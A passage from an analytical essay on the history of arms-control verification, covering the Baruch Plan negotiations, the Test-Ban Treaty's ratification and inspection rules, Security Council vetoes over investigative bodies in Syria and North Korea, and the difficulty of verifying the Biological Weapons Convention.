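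Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order with his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which began with the ban. States would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all stocks within three months of signing, according to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening. Each state would punish its own violators. One committee would arrange an exchange of atomic information, including industrial methods, and another would work on policing. Wu quotes Joseph Nogee, who wrote a book on Soviet policy in these talks, as saying that the proposals "really constituted no plan at all".

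In July Gromyko rejected the American plan as a whole and in each of its parts. In the autumn the commission's scientific committee, including its Soviet member, reported that it had found no technical reason to think control impossible, but agreement went no further. When the delegates discussed a world inventory of uranium and thorium, a Soviet delegate said his country could easily take part. The others asked whether an international body would carry out the inventory, and Gromyko replied, after some delay, that national control would be sufficient. The sociologist Edward Shils tells this story in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948).

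Baruch pressed for a decision by the end of the year, although several friendly delegations wanted a more conciliatory text. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

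The talks continued for almost three more years. In February 1947 Gromyko submitted twelve amendments, one of which seemed to accept international management of atomic plants. About two weeks later the Soviet delegation called such management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". In June the Soviet government proposed periodic inspection of the plants that states declared, and special investigations of anything suspicious. This was close to what Lilienthal's group had considered and rejected. The commission reported an impasse in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

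### What each side would hold if the process stopped

Both plans were meant to end with no state having atomic bombs, but they exposed different countries along the way. The table below follows the American plan. Baruch left most of the stages open, so the table fills them in from the schedule that Acheson's committee and the consultants had sketched.

| Step in the American plan | What the United States gives up or reveals | What the Soviet Union gives up or reveals | Position if the process stops here |
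|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | Some secret theory | Nothing | The US keeps its bombs, plants and know-how; a capable rival may have saved up to a year |
| The Authority starts work and surveys uranium and thorium | Most of its remaining scientific secrets, and data on its ore | Data on its ore, and access for foreign surveyors | The US keeps its bombs and plants, and now knows about Soviet uranium |
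| The Authority takes over production | Control of its plants, and industrial know-how | The right to make bomb material itself | The US still has bombs, and the seized plants would be on its soil; the Soviet Union may have no plant yet |
| Controls are fully working | Bomb production, the stockpile and the design of the bomb | Nothing further | Several countries have plants they could seize, but the US has more experience of making bombs |

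The Soviet sequence is less certain because Gromyko did not say in 1946 how his controls would work. The last row therefore uses the Soviet proposals of June 1947.

| Step in the Soviet plan | What the United States gives up or reveals | What the Soviet Union gives up or reveals | Position if the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| States sign the ban | Bomb production | A promise not to make bombs | The US keeps its stockpile; nobody checks the Soviet promise |
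| Three months pass | The stockpile | Nothing, since it has no bombs | The US keeps its plants and trained staff; the Soviet Union can continue its programme in secret |
| States exchange information | Industrial methods | Whatever it has learned | The Soviet programme has American methods and no inspectors |
| States agree on controls | Access to declared plants | Access to declared plants | Each side relies on inspectors who normally see only what the other has declared |

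Lilienthal's group saw the advantage their schedule gave the United States as a merit. They assured readers that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published this, and Baruch offered a copy to every delegation on the commission, so Soviet officials could read that the plan would leave them worse off than the Americans if it failed halfway. The group also acknowledged that as long as all the plants were in the United States, other countries had to rely on its peaceful intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

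Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required the Soviet Union to disclose both its progress and its uranium before the United States decided whether to continue.

Zaidi and Dafoe make the same point and describe the early survey as a hidden American veto. They add that the United States would not have reciprocated at that stage, which seems too strong. Baruch proposed a survey of the whole world, and the consultants said that every member would have to share what it knew about raw materials. Disclosure could have hurt the Americans, since General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had been secretly trying to corner the world's best uranium. But the survey would not have affected America's existing bombs, and it could have shown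 an attacker where to strike to keep the Soviet Union from building its first.

The Soviet order was just as lopsided, though the United States would have kept its plants and could have started building bombs again. Shils points out that Soviet delegates never said whether destroying a bomb meant destroying the uranium or plutonium inside it or just the casing and mechanism. If it meant only the casing and mechanism, American engineers could have rebuilt the stockpile fairly quickly. Washington's real objection was that it would have had no way of knowing what Soviet engineers were building during those months.

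### Why no order seemed to suit both

The argument that the talks were bound to fail over sequence has three premises:

1. The country that is ahead will not give up its weapons until controls on everyone else are working.
2. The country that is behind will not accept controls that stop it from catching up while the leader still has its weapons.
3. Any plan has to put one of these steps before the other.

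If all three are true, no order is acceptable to both countries.

The United States plainly would not disarm first. It had demanded safeguards at each stage in every commitment it made on atomic energy, and the Senate expected Baruch to hold to that. It also had a reason to keep the bomb regardless of the order of the steps, because it had sent much of its army home and was counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Even perfect atomic controls would have done nothing about the Soviet army. Groves thought the United States should keep the bomb until the world had enforceably outlawed war itself, which he did not expect to happen.

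Even some of the Americans who supported international control did not care much about getting it. Zaidi and Dafoe find that several of the most powerful were cautious or cynical. Some wanted public credit for negotiating and expected to blame Moscow when the talks failed. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Baruch and his associates thought they had already offered as much as was safe, and they preferred no deal to a more generous one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Truman's interest seems to have been real early in 1946, but he had lost it by midyear.

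Zaidi and Dafoe do not attribute this cynicism to Lilienthal's group, who they think sincerely believed their plan could work. But because the Soviets opposed the plan, the doubters in Washington never had to. They would probably have objected openly to a version that Moscow liked better.

The United States was protecting a small lead. In January 1946 it had about seven bombs. The number was so secret that one American war plan that month assumed 196, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true figure in 1947. An early inventory would have shown the Soviet Union how weak the American position was, so Washington had another reason to schedule disclosure of the stockpile late.

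There is good evidence for the second premise too. In the Soviet press's first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition. The Soviet government also distrusted the body that would be in charge in the meantime. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international controller would in practice be American.

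A country that is behind gives up more in a freeze the sooner it would otherwise have caught up. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union was twenty years from a bomb. If he had been right, it would have given up little during a transition of several years, since it would have had no bomb by then anyway. But Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, and it took four years. The American plan could therefore have kept the Soviet Union unarmed past the date when it would have had its own bomb, while American bombs still existed. Officials who believed Groves badly underestimated how much they were asking the Soviet Union to give up. Stalin could also avoid the problem of who gives up what first without any treaty, by waiting until his scientists had finished.

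The third premise is the weakest, because two countries can take small steps in turn. The United States could, for example, have given the Authority part of its bomb material each time the Soviet government opened another region to surveyors. A State Department plan of December 1945, drafted under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, had already proposed letting a new stage begin before the previous one was complete. The UN resolution that created the commission again required each stage to succeed before the next could start. Shils complains that the Americans and their allies never tried to work out a "telescoped timing scheme" that would have both reassured the Americans while they disarmed and shortened the period in which only they had bombs.

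Such a scheme would have been difficult to draft. A government can replace a bomb it gives up if it still has its plants, but it cannot undo the disclosure of where its mines are. The two sides would have had to agree on how much bomb material a survey was worth, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments may disagree about both their relative power and the value of each stage. A stockpile of seven bombs is also hard to divide into many small instalments, and Soviet officials would have had to take the Americans' word for the total. Neither side proposed a scheme of this kind, so we cannot tell from the talks whether a fair sequence existed.

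### What Stalin and Molotov wanted

Taking turns helps only if both governments want to complete the process. The historian David Holloway examines the Soviet side in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's papers. Most are cables from the last three months of 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who was at the UN in New York.

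On 12 October Skobel'tsyn wrote to Molotov and Lavrentii Beria, another senior official, complaining that the Soviet delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov denounced the Baruch Plan before the General Assembly as a way of preserving the American monopoly, and warned that one side's atomic bombs might be met with atomic bombs from the other, "and perhaps something else".

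On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. His only comment was that the arrangements for atomic energy should be separate from those for reducing other arms, since the atomic arrangements would be permanent and the others temporary.

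So Stalin did approve international inspection, at least as a phrase in a resolution. Molotov justified it to him by saying that the Soviet position was drawing criticism. Holloway concludes that this attention to wording does not mean either man thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted a bomb and, in the meantime, to deny the United States any political benefit from being the only country with one. Criticising Baruch while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative suited both aims. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

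It would be a mistake to treat this as proof.

The cables date from months after the two plans came into conflict and are mostly about wording and tactics. Holloway reports none in which Stalin considers how he would respond to a better offer. Gromyko was recalling a policy he had spent years defending. The bomb programme is firmer evidence, because Stalin started it ten months before Baruch presented his plan, although a government might also start such a programme to have something to bargain with.

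Moscow still wanted a ban on atomic weapons two and a half years after Gromyko's first speech. During 1947 Gromyko had shown some interest in quotas that would divide atomic production among countries, and Shils thought the majority should have followed this up. But a draft directive to Soviet delegates from November 1948, listed in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, stated that quotas were no use without a ban on the weapons.

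### Whether a better offer could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Besides the problem of stages, they point to Soviet fear of inspectors, weak support in Washington, Stalin's commitment to his bomb, and the growing quarrel over Europe and Iran. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policy would have changed the result. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors were more accommodating, or where the two countries had equal atomic and conventional forces.

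Shils, writing while the commission was winding down, put more of the blame on American rigidity. He thought the United States should have offered the faster timetable and given way on the veto. He also suggested offering a treaty like the ban on poison gas, which forbade use but not research or stockpiling. He did not claim that Moscow would have accepted any of this, but he faulted the Americans for never finding out.

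His account of Soviet motives is less convincing now. He believed that Soviet leaders obstructed the talks largely because they did not grasp how important the bomb was, which is hard to believe given Stalin's crash programme to build one. The programme also weakens the case for a better offer, which might have persuaded a government that misunderstood the bomb but probably not one that was racing to build it.

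Some American scientists suggested avoiding the problem by postponing large-scale atomic power everywhere. If no country had big civilian plants, nobody could divert material from them, and the Authority would have far less to own. Shils doubted this would help, because inspectors would still have to fly over Soviet territory and watch the mines, and the Soviet Union had already refused an international survey of its minerals.

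Zaidi and Dafoe's pessimism seems right for a treaty that would have abolished the bomb. Stalin was determined to have the weapon, and the Americans were relying on theirs to defend Europe. A fairer sequence would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint without changing either fact. Still, "overdetermined" is a strong word for a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the obstacles as interrelated, and the quarrel over Europe was one reason Washington wanted to keep the bomb and Moscow feared inspectors. If that quarrel had eased, several obstacles might have shrunk together.

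The smaller bargain is harder to dismiss. Soviet delegates often cited the poison-gas ban as a success, so they might have found it awkward to refuse an atomic version. Neither country would have had to surrender or reveal anything first, and an international authority would have had nothing to own or inspect.

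## Who can block a body: ratification, vetoes and punishment

The 1946 talks also stalled over Baruch's demand for punishments that no state could veto, because Gromyko would not give up the Soviet veto in the UN Security Council.

A veto point is a person, legislature, state or voting rule that can by itself stop a verification body from starting, ruling or continuing. Most bodies face several veto points at different times.

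| When it acts | Example | Who can refuse | What a refusal leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the body starts | Ratification of the test-ban treaty | Any of 44 named states | Sensors without inspectors |
| When someone must rule on a violation | UN penalties for a proven breach | Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council | A finding without a penalty |
| When the mandate runs out | UN investigators for Syria and North Korea | The same five | Nothing, unless governments build a substitute |

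### Forty-four names on a list

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, so any one of them can block it indefinitely by not ratifying. The Chemical Weapons Convention, negotiated a few years earlier, needed ratification by any 65 states.

The stricter rule came out of the last weeks of talks at the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating forum in Geneva. Most diplomats had assumed that this clause would be easy to settle once they had agreed on the rest, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history by a disarmament group. Instead, Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that the treaty not take effect until every country able to carry out a nuclear test had ratified it, which meant the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan.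 India, China and Israel objected to wording that so obviously singled them out, so negotiators looked for a longer list that would happen to include all eight.

Britain suggested that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty take effect only after ratification by the 37 countries due to host the main seismic stations or the laboratories of its monitoring network. India called this coercion and withdrew its facilities from the network. The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, then proposed that 75 ratifications be enough if the full list had not ratified within five years. Any of those 75 states could first ask for a conference, where a two-thirds majority could decide to go ahead. Russia and Britain rejected this outright, and together with China they opposed every kind of waiver. Ramaker dropped the proposal. His final text required ratification by the members of the Conference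 on Disarmament that had nuclear reactors by the IAEA's count, and India could not take itself off that list.

India responded by blocking the whole treaty in the Conference, which works by consensus. The talks ended in August 1996 without agreement, as the physicians' group IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September. This got around India's veto in the Conference, but the text still required all 44 listed states to ratify before the treaty could take effect.

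The treaty offers only a weak remedy for holdouts. States that have ratified it can hold a conference on how to speed up ratification by the others, but they cannot waive the rule. Some delegates in Geneva dismissed this as a "handwringing conference". States held the fourteenth such conference in 2025.

### The Senate's refusal and Russia's reversal

President Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. American ratification needs two thirds of the Senate, but on 13 October 1999 the treaty received 48 votes in favour and 51 against (Voteview, *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*). It was the first arms control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age, according to *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999).

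According to the Arms Control Association, the hearings that month dealt with whether the United States could tell if other countries were cheating, and whether it could keep its own warheads safe and reliable without testing them. The Clinton administration's answer to the second question was a "stockpile stewardship" programme, which examines ageing warheads and simulates explosions on computers. But six former defence secretaries warned Senate leaders in a letter that confidence in the stockpile "would inevitably decline". One opponent of the treaty quoted the letter in a *Senate Floor Speech*.

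Better sensors or more inspectors might have reassured senators who worried about cheating, but not those who thought the United States needed to test its warheads. Those senators would have opposed a ban even if every other country had obeyed it.

The Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, said afterwards that the vote had been about the substance of the treaty. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, disagrees and blames partisan divisions, miscalculation by the treaty's supporters, and senators who never explored the issues. Kimball has long campaigned for the treaty, but the timetable supports part of his complaint. The hearings lasted three days, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee, which is responsible for treaties.

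Still, a mishandled debate cannot explain why the Senate has not held a second vote in 27 years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never had the votes. Donald Trump's first administration declined to resubmit the treaty, and Joe Biden supported it without pressing the Senate to reconsider.

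The American refusal also gave other governments an excuse. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, during its war in Ukraine. It cited the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia remains a signatory. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, in *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), listed 36 of the 44 as having ratified, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* now lists 35. The nine missing are the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea, Egypt and Iran.

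Seven of those nine have nuclear weapons. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, but it is not on the list, so the treaty is no closer to taking effect.

### What runs without the treaty

The treaty's signatories began building its monitoring network without waiting for it to take effect. They set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and its staff started work in Vienna the following March. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations detect tremors in the ground or sound waves in the sea and the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 293 stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

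Governments that refuse to ratify still take part. In 2025, for example, the organisation certified a new station in China and recertified one in the United States.

The network recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was small, at under a kiloton, but seismic stations picked it up, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that leaks from underground nuclear explosions. The xenon mattered because a seismic signal can show that something exploded without showing that it was nuclear. After the second test, in 2009, the network found no radioactive gas. Few people doubted that test because North Korea had announced it, but if the government had denied it, only an on-site visit could have settled whether the explosion was nuclear.

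In such a case, the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, lets any member request an on-site inspection based on the network's data or its own national technical means. The organisation's 51-member Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide. Under this "green light" rule, at least 30 members must vote in favour, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. After 25 days they would report, and from then on a "red light" rule applies, so the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. The council can also penalise a state for a frivolous request, for instance by making it pay for the preparations.

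No single state could veto an inspection under these rules, but the council will not exist until the treaty is in force. States that have ratified the treaty might agree to apply it provisionally among themselves, but the Acronym Institute doubted that this would give anyone the authority to inspect. The organisation has therefore only been able to practise inspections. It held a full-scale exercise in Jordan in 2014 and spent 2025 preparing the next one, in Namibia.

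This gap mattered in practice in late 2025, when President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both denied (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Trump also said he had ordered American testing to resume, though no test had followed by September 2026. If the three countries had ratified the treaty and it were in force, the United States could have requested an inspection of a Russian or Chinese test site.

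Countries have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty's supporters credit it with creating a norm against testing, and a monitoring network that makes secret tests risky has probably helped. But the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began, so some of this restraint must have other causes.

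### Punishing a great power

If inspectors found evidence of a test, the treaty's members could suspend the offender's rights, recommend joint action or take the case to the United Nations. The Security Council would then decide on any binding penalty, which the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France could veto.

Baruch wanted to remove the Security Council veto in cases involving atomic weapons. He told the UN commission in June 1946 that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". Lilienthal's group estimated that a government that seized an atomic plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, and he did not want a violator to use that time to block action in the Council.

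The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties. Wu's study, *The Baruch Plan*, suggests that they thought penalties were politically unworkable at the time, while the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says they did not want to imply mistrust of the Soviet Union. They accepted that their own plan would only provide warning, and argued that absolute security was unattainable. President Truman sided with Baruch.

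Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept something that Washington had refused for itself a year earlier. In the talks on the UN Charter, American experts had looked for a voting formula that would let the Council override a permanent member. They gave up because their own government would not allow others to send American forces into action without its consent, and they did not believe Congress would either.

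His delegation answered that giving up the veto for this one purpose would not weaken the Charter, because states would join the atomic treaty freely. The delegation also listed in advance the offences that would count as serious, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. It pointed out that the Charter already lets states defend themselves against armed attack without asking the Council, and suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some preparations for an atomic one.

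That last argument weakens Baruch's case for removing the veto. If seizing a plant counted as an armed attack, the United States and its allies could respond without a vote. The veto would not protect the violator, and Baruch would have had little need for the clause he was disputing with the Soviet Union.

Gromyko replied in July that undermining the unanimity of the great powers would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal". The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN, and Shils writes that it took comfort in the veto against a hostile majority. Earlier, when the powers agreed to create the atomic commission, the Soviet Union had insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters.

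General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, made the most telling objection, even though Canada supported the American plan. If a great power broke the treaty, he said, it would not matter whether that power cast a veto or simply resisted. Other countries could overcome it only by force, and "the use of force against a great power means war". A voting rule cannot make such a war less dangerous, and governments unwilling to fight it will find a reason not to, whatever the rule allows.

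In December 1946 Gromyko made a small concession by agreeing that the control body could decide inspection matters by majority vote "in appropriate cases". No country could then have vetoed day-to-day decisions about access, but the great powers would have kept their veto over punishment. The test-ban treaty adopted much the same division fifty years later. According to Wu, Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations, believed that exploring the idea would have moved the argument to less sensitive issues. But Baruch insisted on his original proposal.

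A compromise on the veto probably would not have saved the plan. That October a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. But Baruch's stubbornness on the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan, in Bechhoefer's phrase, "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could publicly defend the UN Charter and say much less about inspectors.

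McNaughton's objection is weaker for smaller states. Other countries can punish a weak state without a major war, so a veto by its protector can decide whether it is punished.

### Bodies with an expiry date

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up the stocks it declared. Reports of chlorine attacks soon followed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate for attribution, which means identifying who used it. In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create a body for attribution, the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, with a one-year mandate.

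In 2016 the mechanism found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine in three attacks and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas in one. The Council renewed the mechanism's mandate for a second year that November. In February 2017, Western governments proposed sanctions based on the findings, but Russia and China vetoed them. A proven violation had gone unpunished, as Baruch had feared, but the investigators could continue their work for the time being.

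In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. That October, two days before the mechanism released its report on the attack, Russia vetoed another renewal, arguing that the Council should read the findings first. The report blamed the Syrian government. Russia rejected it, partly because the investigators had not visited the site, and in November it cast two more vetoes on consecutive days. The second blocked a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension, and the mechanism closed.

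Its replacement came from the OPCW, where decisions need a two-thirds majority of those voting and no state has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify attackers. Russia objected that attribution was the Security Council's business. The new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Syria had not let the team in. In 2021 the members used their own powers to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

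The same veto was used differently in the case of North Korea. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on the country in 2006, and in 2009 it added a panel of experts to monitor whether governments were applying them. The panel could not inspect anything in North Korea, but it collected shipping records, satellite pictures and reports from governments, and regularly published its findings on smuggling networks and cyber thefts. The Council renewed the panel's mandate every spring.

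By 2024 the panel was investigating accusations from several governments that Russia was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions Russia had voted for. On 28 March Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained. In the last days before the panel's mandate ended on 30 April, its experts reported that debris from a missile that had hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon.

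Russia had also asked the Council to put an expiry date on the sanctions themselves, but the Council did not. The sanctions therefore stay in force unless the Council passes a new resolution to lift them, which the United States could veto. The panel expired each year unless the Council renewed it, so under the same voting rule, Russia's veto alone ended it.

Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 as a substitute for the UN panel. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. A Security Council veto cannot stop the team, but it has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Both can dismiss its reports as the work of their opponents, which was harder with the UN panel because it had included a Russian and a Chinese expert.

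A permanent mandate does not fully protect a body, because it still needs money. The test-ban organisation's members froze its budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, although the organisation warns that it cannot keep running monitoring equipment that is past its useful life. A large contributor can also weaken a body by restricting its funding, without voting against it. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, describes US restrictions on money for two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department itself says advance US security.

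### Whether fewer vetoes would help

A state that cannot block a body can still decline to join it, which is the difficulty with the obvious reform of removing vetoes.

The test-ban treaty, for example, would probably have taken effect long ago under the fallback that Ramaker proposed, since 157 states had ratified it by 2012. Its members could now request inspections, but only members would have to admit inspectors, and seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states might still be outside the treaty. In that case, inspectors could go to Britain and France, but not to the test sites in Nevada, the Russian Arctic or western China.

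Bringing the treaty into force without every required country would still be useful. The ban would bind most of the world, the organisation would have a settled legal status, and Russia could not have pointed to the treaty's not being in force when it revoked its ratification. The strict rule has not achieved what its defenders wanted. Britain, Russia and China refused every waiver because they did not want to be bound while other countries stayed free to test, but of the three, only Britain has ratified the treaty and not revoked its ratification. Still, nobody knows whether Britain would have signed a treaty that let India stay out.

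The Security Council veto was plainly a concession to get the major powers to join. The American experts who gave up on their voting formula in 1945 expected Congress to reject a United Nations that could commit American troops against the government's will. They had good reason to, since the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War. Without vetoes, the Council might have had neither the United States nor the Soviet Union as a member.

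The OPCW's experience is more encouraging. In 2018 a majority voted to create a team of investigators despite Russia's opposition, and Russia complained but did not leave the convention. If it had left, it would have lost its say in the organisation and invited suspicion about its own chemical weapons. States seem to tolerate losing a vote in a body they have already joined, even when they would not have agreed to the same rule at the start. But a government that has watched a majority expand an organisation's powers may read the next treaty's voting rules more carefully.

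Expiry dates involve a similar bargain. The Syria mechanism began with a one-year mandate and produced findings for two years before Russia closed it in 2017. Russia could not have closed a permanent mechanism, but it might well have vetoed its creation in 2015, which could have prevented those findings.

Negotiators have found one way to make the veto support enforcement. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions but allowed any party to the deal to declare that Iran was seriously breaking it. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia accepted this in 2015, when the deal was attractive and the return of sanctions seemed a distant risk. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later.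 Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return, so they declared the sanctions void.

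## Telling permitted work from banned work: the biological weapons protocol

Rules for punishing violations matter only if inspectors can recognise a violation. They usually can at a missile base, but they may not be able to at a vaccine factory, because much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make biological weapons.

### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology "dual use" does little to explain why governments have limited some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry and other military work.

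The harder it is to tell permitted work from banned work, the more monitoring an agreement needs. A missile silo is a hardened launch tube in the ground, usually at an isolated military site, while civilian space rockets lift off from large pads above ground, so a satellite photograph is enough to tell them apart. Drug companies make medicines and vaccines by growing microbes in fermenters, which are closed tanks of nutrient broth, and a weapons programme could use the same tanks to grow anthrax. A satellite photograph shows only the factory roof. Even an inspector beside the tank would have to ask what had been in it, read the production records and perhaps take a sample.

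Monitoring exposes more when the inspected work is integrated with other civilian or military work. An inspector at a missile silo learns about the missile force and little else. But an inspector reading records at a drug factory may learn how the company makes its most profitable product, and one at a military laboratory may learn which diseases the army cannot yet treat.

A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so the 1964 American proposal to freeze missile forces included inspections of both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger. US intelligence could tell them apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this. Vaynman and Volpe add that the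 rockets themselves had begun to look different.

They graded 24 technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons. Some changed grade over time, which produced 29 cases.

| Military use is | Integration | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2, including long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements, with various kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16, including warships | Agreements in many cases, with monitoring from outside or restricted inspections |
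| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6, including nuclear technology | Agreements in three cases, including intrusive inspection of nuclear plants |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5, including drones and cyber weapons | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification |

The pattern fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory, but they assigned the grades and judged the outcomes themselves, and the biological case shows how much judgement this took. They grade modern biotechnology as hard to distinguish, with low integration in armed forces and high integration in the civilian economy. Chemical technology gets the same grades, yet they place it in the low-integration row because they judge that the chemical industry had fewer secrets to lose and that governments could persuade it to accept inspectors. The grades alone therefore do not predict that the biological talks would fail where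 the chemical ones succeeded. Vaynman and Volpe rate the biological case as only "moderate" support, since their theory would not have predicted even the 1972 convention.

### What the convention asks of an inspector

The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins based on why a country holds them, rather than naming particular germs. A country may hold only the kinds and amounts that medicine, protection against disease or another peaceful use can justify (Paris, 2002, *The Expansion of the Biological Weapons Convention*). The convention also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Doctors and vaccine makers can therefore work with dangerous microbes, and the ban still covers agents that nobody has discovered or engineered yet.

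To tell whether anthrax in a freezer is a violation, an inspector therefore has to decide what it is for and whether the laboratory has more than that purpose requires.

Purpose is hard to check because the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and the difference may lie only in what the scientists' superiors intend. Limits on quantity are also of little use, partly because microbes multiply, so a government can keep a small vial and grow enough for a weapon when it wants one (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, 2002). The amounts needed for a weapon are also small. The US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax, released upwind of Washington, could kill between 130,000 and three million people.

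An inspector can compare a plant's capabilities with its stated purpose. Suppose a company says it makes a vaccine for cattle, but its factory has far more fermenters than the cattle market could need, and equipment for drying microbes into a fine powder. None of that proves a weapons programme, but it gives the inspector something to ask about. In *Allergic Reaction* (2001), the biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg argues that inspectors do not need to know exactly what a facility is doing, only whether its capabilities make sense for its stated purpose.

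### The measures in the 2001 draft

A group of government experts studied the problem in 1992 and 1993 and listed 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to medical examination of staff. They concluded that no single measure could reliably separate permitted from banned work, but that combinations would help. In 1995 countries began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would give the convention a verification body. In March 2001 the chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a complete draft that combined declarations, visits and investigations.

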